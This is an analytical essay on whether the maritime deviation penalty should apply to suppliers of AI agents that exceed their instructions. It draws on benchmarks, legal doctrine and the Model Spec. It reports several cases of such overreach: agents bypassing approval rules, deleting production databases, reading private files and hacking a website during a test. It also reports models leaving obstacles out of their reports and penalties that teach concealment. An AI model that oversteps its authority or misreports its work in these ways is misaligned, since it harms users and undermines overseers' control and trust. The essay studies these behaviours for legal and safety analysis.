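The *Tregenna*'s master went the wrong way because a telegram never reached him, whereas the *Tasman Pioneer*'s master took a narrow channel to save half an hour. AI agents also depart from their instructions in both ways, by missing information and by taking shortcuts. Calling an agent's shortcut "chosen" need only mean that the agent had a permitted way to proceed and took another, regardless of what happened inside the model.

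None of the three studies sorts its cases by cause, so the grouping in the table involves some judgement. The complaint counts come from the Reddit study, and its categories match the causes only roughly. An agent can go ahead without confirmation with any of the four causes.

| Cause | Closest category of complaint | Nearer to |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or ambiguous instruction | None | A missed telegram |
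| Blocked task | Bypassing a security control (88) | A chosen shortcut |
| Helpful extra | Work outside the task (498) | A chosen shortcut if the request was clear |
| Disregard of an express prohibition | Ignoring an explicit instruction (863) | A chosen shortcut, unless the prohibition had dropped out of use |

**Missing or ambiguous instruction.** In one benchmark task, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human checker marked the extra details as unauthorised, but the AI judge did not. It is hard to accuse an agent of ignoring a limit when its reviewers disagree about where the limit was.

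Another trigger in this group is an old instruction that stays in the agent's memory after circumstances have changed. The agent has been told the wrong thing, much like the *Tregenna*'s master. But the benchmark always includes a clue that the instruction has expired, just as the master had a charterparty that should have made him ask.

Sometimes whoever set up the agent is at fault for the missing limit. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

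In a **blocked task**, the permitted route is slow or seems to lead nowhere, and another route is open. In one benchmark task, a user asks for this quarter's target figure, which should be in the agent's workspace. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps without finishing. This is the closest match to the *Tasman Pioneer*, because the agent crossed a limit to try to complete its task. The table has only 88 complaints about this kind of failure, but survey participants rated its seriousness 4.2 out of 5, among the highest scores in the study.

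**Helpful extra.** The purchase of the eggs is an example. Nothing blocked the task, and the journalist had asked only for information. This kind of overreach is difficult to train away because some users would have been glad of the purchase, and an agent that never went beyond the literal request would be tiresome to use. The extra step resembles a shortcut when the request is clear, as "find" is, but it would be a case of ambiguity if the request were something like "sort out breakfast".

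**Disregard of an express prohibition.** Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze, after he had told it to make no changes. This looks like the plainest example of a chosen shortcut, but the agent may instead have lost track of the order. One of the benchmark's triggers is so much ordinary material that the model loses track of a limit it read earlier. If that happened here, the agent received the order, but the order no longer had any effect when the agent acted. The cause would then be closer to a lost telegram, although the result for the user is the same.

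The table's figure of 863, or 13.0 per cent of the Reddit failures, covers all explicit instructions, including trivial ones. The share of complaints about agents not following instructions or agreed plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by giving them larger tasks.

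### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Training an agent to overcome obstacles may also make it more likely to exceed its limits. OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for complex work with little supervision. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the release, according to a Reuters report cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

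Details of OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra come mainly from the Wall Street Journal, whose account other outlets summarise. The model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission and used external tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also did not always report accurately what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

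The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. These reports give no failure rates, so they don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the models in the benchmark. They do show that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to give up a planned product.

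OpenAI has since released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from October that it says is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to disclose what got in its way (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

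Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) relays a finding from OpenAI's safety document that reports by the new GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter version, Sol, more often leave out obstacles the models met. A user who does not know that a task was blocked has less reason to check how the agent finished it. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause.

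## Whether a deviation penalty suits AI agents

People who cannot see how an agent finished a task might reasonably want a contract that makes deviation expensive for the company behind it. The sea carrier's penalty is one existing model, but no published work appears to apply it to AI agents. *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Carey, 2026) comes closest, and studies the carrier's liability for cargo when the ship is autonomous. Lawyers and computer scientists have written plenty about AI agents that exceed their authority, but they argue from agency law, tort and product liability, and none of them makes the comparison with ships.

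Judges would probably not make the comparison either. Mills recounts that they once stretched the deviation rule to every kind of bailment, but American courts have refused to remove a road haulier's liability limit when its lorry took another route. They refused even though shippers often had compelling arguments that land and sea carriage were similar enough for the rule to cover both, according to *The Material Deviation Doctrine Hits the Road*, an article by the US law firm Lane Powell. A court that will not apply the rule to a lorry is unlikely to apply it to software. The practical question is whether legislators, or customers negotiating a contract, should want something like it.

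### Three penalties and who bears them

The closest parallel is a penalty on the supplier, the company that provides the agent under a contract. Like a carrier, a supplier sets its price with certain protections in mind, and the most valuable is usually a cap on its liability. Under a deviation rule, the supplier would lose that cap once its agent did something the instructions did not authorise.

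A developer can instead penalise the model in training. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a common method in which a second program scores the model's outputs and the training software adjusts the model to produce fewer low-scoring ones. If out-of-scope actions score badly, the next version of the model should take fewer of them, but users harmed by the previous version get no compensation. Experiments have also shown that penalties in training can teach a model to hide a behaviour rather than stop it.

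The third possibility is to take permissions away from the agent. If it posts on a forum uninvited, its user can disconnect it from the forum account or insist on approving each post. OpenAI went much further in July 2026, after one of its agents, during a test, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Quartz (2026) reports that the company described the model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from further research access.

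Removing an agent's permissions takes effect at once and needs no lawyers, but the user bears part of the penalty because an agent with fewer permissions does less work. Removing permissions also works only for limits that software can enforce. Conventional access controls draw a sharp line between what a program may and may not do, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas people give agents their limits in ordinary language. For example, a company can block its agent from the payment system, but it can't easily make the system reject purchases that the company's owner would find silly.

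How strict these penalties should be depends partly on what is wrong with a harmless departure. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user called Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. She finds that the deleted messages were only promotions. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent exceeded its authority anyway, and that the damage is to her trust and sense of control.

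This resembles the argument that a ship on another route is making another voyage. It is a good reason to penalise the model in training even when no harm followed, because the model might delete a signed contract next week by behaving the same way. It is a much weaker reason to charge the supplier for an unrelated loss the following month, which Zhang and colleagues do not propose.

### Authority, stated and implied

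In law, an agent is normally a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to anything, and Riedl and Desai warn against equating it with a human agent. They still find the legal account of authority useful, because principals have never been able to write down every instruction.

In one example, a principal tells an agent to spend at most $100 sending a document that must arrive by 10 a.m. The US Postal Service would charge $75 and UPS $95. If the post has been unreliable lately, the agent can probably choose UPS, even though nobody mentioned UPS. An agent's actual authority includes implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded both the stated and the implied authority, and may have to pay the extra $50.

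That remedy is far milder than the one in *Hain*. If the courier's van crashed and destroyed a document worth $10,000, an agent liable only for overspending would still owe $50, but under a deviation rule the agent might owe the $10,000.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, follows a similar pattern. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a principle added in September 2025 compares the model to a consultant with a scope of work, who may act only with the client's explicit or implicit agreement on actions, subgoals and costs. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, also bars a model from getting round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

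Outsiders have to judge an agent's authority by appearances. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, if a company gives an employee a senior title and a matching email signature, a seller can generally hold the company to a contract the employee signs, even if the employee had private orders not to sign it. A business that gives an AI agent a company email address and lets it negotiate might likewise have to honour a bad deal. After Air Canada's chatbot offered a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal rejected that argument (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

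A principal who has paid for a human agent's mistake can try to recover the money from the agent. If the agent is software, the principal can pursue only the companies that supplied it. A small purchase, such as a dozen eggs, doesn't need a legal doctrine because, as Riedl and Desai note, the bank can often reverse the payment. For a large loss, the customer has to turn to the supplier, and the cap on the supplier's liability can limit how much the customer recovers.

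### What the supplier's contract leaves

Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. They also tend to make the customer responsible for checking what the product does. Terms differ and suppliers revise them often, but a general cap does not distinguish between authorised and unauthorised acts. An English court would follow the House of Lords' approach in *Photo Production* when interpreting the clause, and a cap on all claims under the contract would probably cover unauthorised acts too.

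The reasonableness test in the Unfair Contract Terms Act gives software customers a protection that cargo owners mostly lack, because it applies to many standard-form business contracts but hardly at all to sea carriage. A court could therefore refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability without asking whether the agent had exceeded its instructions.

Someone harmed by an agent could also bring a claim for a defective product. Blycha and colleagues summarise article 7(2) of the EU's new Product Liability Directive as making defectiveness depend partly on a product's reasonably foreseeable use and on its ability to go on learning after it reaches the market. A supplier would therefore find it harder to excuse an agent's bad behaviour by saying that the agent learned it later. An out-of-scope action might be evidence of a defect, but the claimant would still have to link the defect to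 the harm. Product liability law has also mostly compensated people for injury or damage to their own property, so it may not help a company that has lost sales.

### A $60,000 cap and a $2 million loss

An online retailer pays $5,000 a month for an agent that maintains its website. The contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, or $60,000. In March the retailer asks the agent to make its product pages load faster. The agent does so, but also rewords the headings of an internal sales report without being asked. The rewording does no harm. In May the website fails for an unrelated reason and the retailer loses $2 million.

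The result depends on the rule and on who was responsible for the failure in May. The table's second column shows the result if the supplier caused the failure by installing a faulty update, in breach of contract. The third shows the result if an outage at another company caused it and the supplier was not to blame.

| Rule | Supplier owes after its own faulty update | Supplier owes after another company's outage |
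|---|---|---|
| The cap as written | $60,000 | Nothing |
| Causation rule (the cap goes only if the March change contributed to the loss) | $60,000 | Nothing |
| Strict rule that removes only the cap | $2 million | Nothing |
| Strict rule as at sea | $2 million | $2 million |

The last row differs from the one above it because a carrier that loses its contract is left with a common carrier's liability, which does not depend on fault. A software supplier has no such liability outside its contract. A legislator who copied the sea rule in full would have to create that liability, which would make the supplier an insurer of the retailer's whole website because of some reworded headings.

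The strict rule multiplies the supplier's bill by 33 in the second column. As in *Hain*, the retailer would have to end the contract to get this result. It would probably lose the right to do so if it had noticed the new headings in March and kept using the agent.

### The case for strictness

Some limits on agents are clearer than any sea route. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example from OpenAI's new Model Spec in which a user wants a business trip to London. The model must first propose precise limits, here a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to arrange everything, and may not cross them even if doing so would serve the user. A supplier whose agent works this way can hardly claim that it did not know the limit. But the supplier should not treat the Model Spec as a description of what its agent will do, because OpenAI said that its current models do not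 yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The customer's bargain also resembles the cargo owner's. A company might accept a $60,000 cap on the supplier's liability for an agent that edits web pages, but want a much higher cap for one that can reorganise its accounts. If the web agent gets into the accounts and scrambles them, a supplier that relies on the cap is claiming protection that the customer agreed to for a smaller job. This is a strong argument for removing the cap for losses in the accounts, but it is harder to extend to a loss that would have happened even if the agent had kept to editing web pages.

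Many departures go undiscovered, so a supplier that pays only for those its customers discover will spend too little on preventing them, as a carrier would. Agents that leave obstacles out of their reports make discovery less likely. The customer then has to reconstruct what happened from logs, which the supplier may control.

Proving the cause can be harder still. If the agent had changed one setting among several thousand instead of some headings, and the website had failed eight weeks and forty updates later, the retailer would struggle to prove that the change caused the failure. Blycha and colleagues think that existing legal processes will be "overwhelmingly inadequate" for tracing who should be liable for an agent's actions. They have an interest in saying so, because they are promoting their own registration system, but the retailer's difficulty is real.

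Supporters of strictness can also point out that customers can't retrain a model, but its developer can, and a supplier can at least choose a better one. Riedl and Desai observe that the law can impose financial and even criminal penalties on human agents but not on software. With the cap in place, the retailer's supplier bears 3 per cent of the $2 million loss and has little financial reason to prevent the rest. Blycha and colleagues add that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so nobody who deploys an agent can plead that its behaviour was unpredictable.

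But this last argument applies equally to a supplier whose agent never touched the sales report. If caps are too low to make suppliers careful, the obvious remedy is a higher cap for everyone. A deviation rule would instead remove the cap for some suppliers and leave the rest with the same weak incentive.

A strict penalty makes more sense when the supplier profits from the deviation. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. The user had set a limit of $500 and never learns of the cheaper offer. This is like the *Zena* going to Burriana for extra cargo while the oranges spoiled. Having to repay $25 only when a customer finds out would not deter the supplier, so a court could reasonably make it pay more.

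### The case against it

Most delegated work has no set route, unlike a voyage. Riedl and Desai think it impractical, if not impossible, to list every acceptable action in advance. In their example, an agent is buying groceries just after bird flu has raised the price of eggs. It can pay the high price or leave out a staple food, and neither choice is plainly outside its authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models doing agentic work are expected to fill in missing details. Customers will sometimes dislike the choices these models make.

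When a shipping contract names no route, a court can hear evidence about the usual one, as it did in *Reardon Smith*. AI agents are too new for most trades to have a usual way of using them. The developers' published rules may not provide a standard either. Difficult cases are the ones that would reach a court, and thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to give any guidance in such cases.

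A supplier that feared losing its cap could protect itself by making the agent ask more questions. Suppose an agent does 5,000 tasks a year and would go out of scope in five of them, but asking one extra question in every task would prevent all five. If each question takes a minute of somebody's time at $60 an hour, the questions cost $5,000 a year, or $1,000 for each out-of-scope action prevented. That is worth paying if the agent can delete a database, but not if it mostly rewords headings. Under a strict rule the supplier would add the questions in both cases, because the customer pays for the lost time.

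There is a larger problem on the same invented figures. An agent that does 5,000 tasks a year and goes out of scope in one in a thousand has a 0.7 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 5,000) of staying in scope all year. More than 99 per cent of customers would therefore have grounds to remove the cap by the end of the first year, if they discovered what had happened. The supplier of a busy agent would effectively have no cap, whereas a carrier can complete most voyages without deviating.

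If the supplier has 1,000 customers like the retailer, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $2 million through the supplier's own fault, the supplier expects ten such losses a year. They cost it $600,000 with the cap and $20 million without it, out of $60 million in fees, so without the cap it would have to raise its prices a good deal. It would also gain little by improving the agent, because one slip loses the cap and further slips add nothing to the penalty. Treating each task as a separate voyage would restore some of the incentive, but the supplier would then lose the cap only for losses during the task in which the agent deviated, which is close to a causation rule.

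Insurers might take on some of this risk. Strict liability would make those who deploy agents liable for harm the agents cause, without proof of fault. Blycha and colleagues call this an open legal question and warn that it would discourage people from using agents unless there is a practical way to manage and insure the exposure. The deviation rule would be harsher, since it would also cover harm that the agent did not cause.

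The penalty may also miss the party whose decision caused the deviation. A small firm that sells an agent built on another company's model can't retrain that model, but the firm would lose its liability cap. Sometimes the customer is at fault for giving the agent access it did not need. Under the strict rule, the *Tasman Pioneer*'s master would not have paid for the loss his shortcut caused, but his employer could at least have dismissed him or given him more time.

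Under the deviation rule, a supplier that spent heavily on precautions would also pay the same $2 million as one that spent nothing. Riedl and Desai describe how eBay spent almost $20 million a year on dealing with counterfeit goods, and won a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany because it had done so. They expect courts to look more kindly on AI companies that take similar steps.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that courts have dealt with similar problems of proof in tort law before. In medical malpractice cases, they have found ways to reach a decision even when it is uncertain whether different treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch concludes that AI agents call for targeted changes to tort law, not a fundamental overhaul.

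Software has an advantage over ships and patients, because engineers can sometimes repeat the event. If the supplier kept a copy of the website from May, it could undo the March change in it and see whether the failure still occurred. This won't always work, since other companies' systems will have changed and a model may act differently on a second run. But it gives a supplier a fair chance to prove that its agent's action was harmless. Putting the burden of proof on the supplier would therefore deal with most of the difficulty, and the cap would still apply if the supplier proved its case.

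Several of these disagreements turn on facts that nobody has yet measured well.

| Point in dispute | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Are agents' limits clear enough for a severe penalty? | How often independent reviewers, given the same instructions and logs, agree on whether an action was in scope |
| Would losing the cap make agents stay in scope, or only make them ask more? | Out-of-scope actions and needless questions under otherwise similar contracts, with and without the penalty |
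| Can a supplier prove that an action was harmless? | The share of real incidents in which a rerun without the action gives a firm answer |
| Do harsher penalties lead to more concealment? | Agents' own reports checked against complete logs, for models trained with mild and severe penalties |
| Is the liability insurable? | Premiums that insurers actually quote for agents without a cap |
| Does the penalty reach the right party? | A count of incidents by who could have prevented them: the developer, the supplier or the customer |

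### What a rescue exception would permit

A ship may leave its route to save life but, under *Scaramanga v Stamp*, not merely to save property. A similar exception for agents would let the supplier keep its liability cap when an agent exceeded its instructions in order to protect someone from serious harm.

An agent that sorts a landlord's email might have orders not to reply to anyone. While the landlord is on a long flight, a tenant writes that the hall smells of gas. A reply telling the tenant to leave the building and ring the gas emergency line would be out of scope, but it would do no harm and might save a life. It is hard to think of a reason to penalise anybody for sending it. The Model Spec's rule against crossing agreed limits counts against the reply, but harm minimisation is another of the five values in the new version. thezvi notes that those values often conflict.

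Now suppose the urgent email is a reminder that the building's insurance lapses at midnight unless someone pays $900. The landlord would very likely want the agent to pay. Under the Hague Rules, a ship's master can leave the route to save property, but the London example suggests that OpenAI wants its models to stay within their limits in this case. The new version also requires a model to warn people about what they may have overlooked, but not to treat its guess about what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

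According to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models differs from the Model Spec in emphasising character over rules. But the two companies take similar positions on unilateral action. The January 2026 version of the constitution also steers the model towards raising concerns or declining to continue, and away from drastic steps of its own.

There are good reasons to keep the exception narrower for agents than for masters. The master in *Scaramanga* could not ask his owners, but an agent can usually message its user in seconds. Emergencies are also easier to fake in an email than at sea, and anyone who knew that an agent would break its limits to prevent a disaster could invent one. Under the new Model Spec, models should support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and a broad emergency power would make an agent harder to supervise.

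An agent can make the opposite mistake and decide that it is only in a test and nothing is at stake. OpenAI now tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. thezvi sensibly asks why the rule does not also cover direct effects.

For property, the better solution is probably a clause agreed in advance that names the event and the response, like the one the timber carrier used in *Renton*. The landlord could tell the agent to pay any insurance renewal under $1,000 if the policy would otherwise lapse within a day. Such a permission still needs care. In another example Clubic describes, a model may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but must stop if a case involves the supplier's bank details.

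### Acting, stopping and asking

An agent that reaches the limit of its authority can go ahead, stop or ask. Suppose it is copying a company's records to a new server overnight and runs out of disk space. It could make room by deleting another team's old files, which it has access but not permission to delete. Each hour of delay costs the company $200, and the office opens in eight hours. The agent estimates a 2 per cent chance that the other team still needs the files, in which case deleting them would cost $50,000.

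Deleting the files has an expected cost of $1,000 (2 per cent of $50,000), and stopping until morning costs $1,600. If the agent asks and someone finds it more space within an hour, the delay costs $200. If nobody answers, the agent waits until morning. Let p be the chance of an answer within the hour. Asking then has an expected cost of 200p + 1,600(1 − p) dollars, which is less than $1,000 when p is above about 43 per cent. Asking is therefore the cheapest choice if the company has anyone reasonably reliable on call.

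If nobody is on call and the chance that the team needs the files is 2 per cent, deleting them costs less on average than stopping. At 4 per cent, deleting them costs $2,000 on average, and the agent should stop. An agent that is about to exceed its authority is poorly placed to judge which figure is right. The loss would also fall on a team that had no say, much as the owner of the cargo bears the loss when a master decides to tow a stranger's ship. For both reasons, an agent that gets no answer should normally wait.

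Stopping partway through a task can itself do damage. A half-copied set of records may be worse than none, so a good agent checks the disk space and asks any questions before it starts. In a new example in the Model Spec, which thezvi quotes, a user asks for a chicken pad Thai. The model finds a peanut allergy mentioned in an old order confirmation and asks about it before ordering.

Asking the user is also the honest response when an agent can't complete a task. Clubic describes a user who tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

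Nobody knows how much asking would reduce out-of-scope actions, because Zhang and colleagues found only an association. Researchers could settle this by giving the same tasks to two groups of agents that are identical except that one group must ask users at fixed points. They would then count the out-of-scope actions, the unfinished tasks and the minutes users spend answering.
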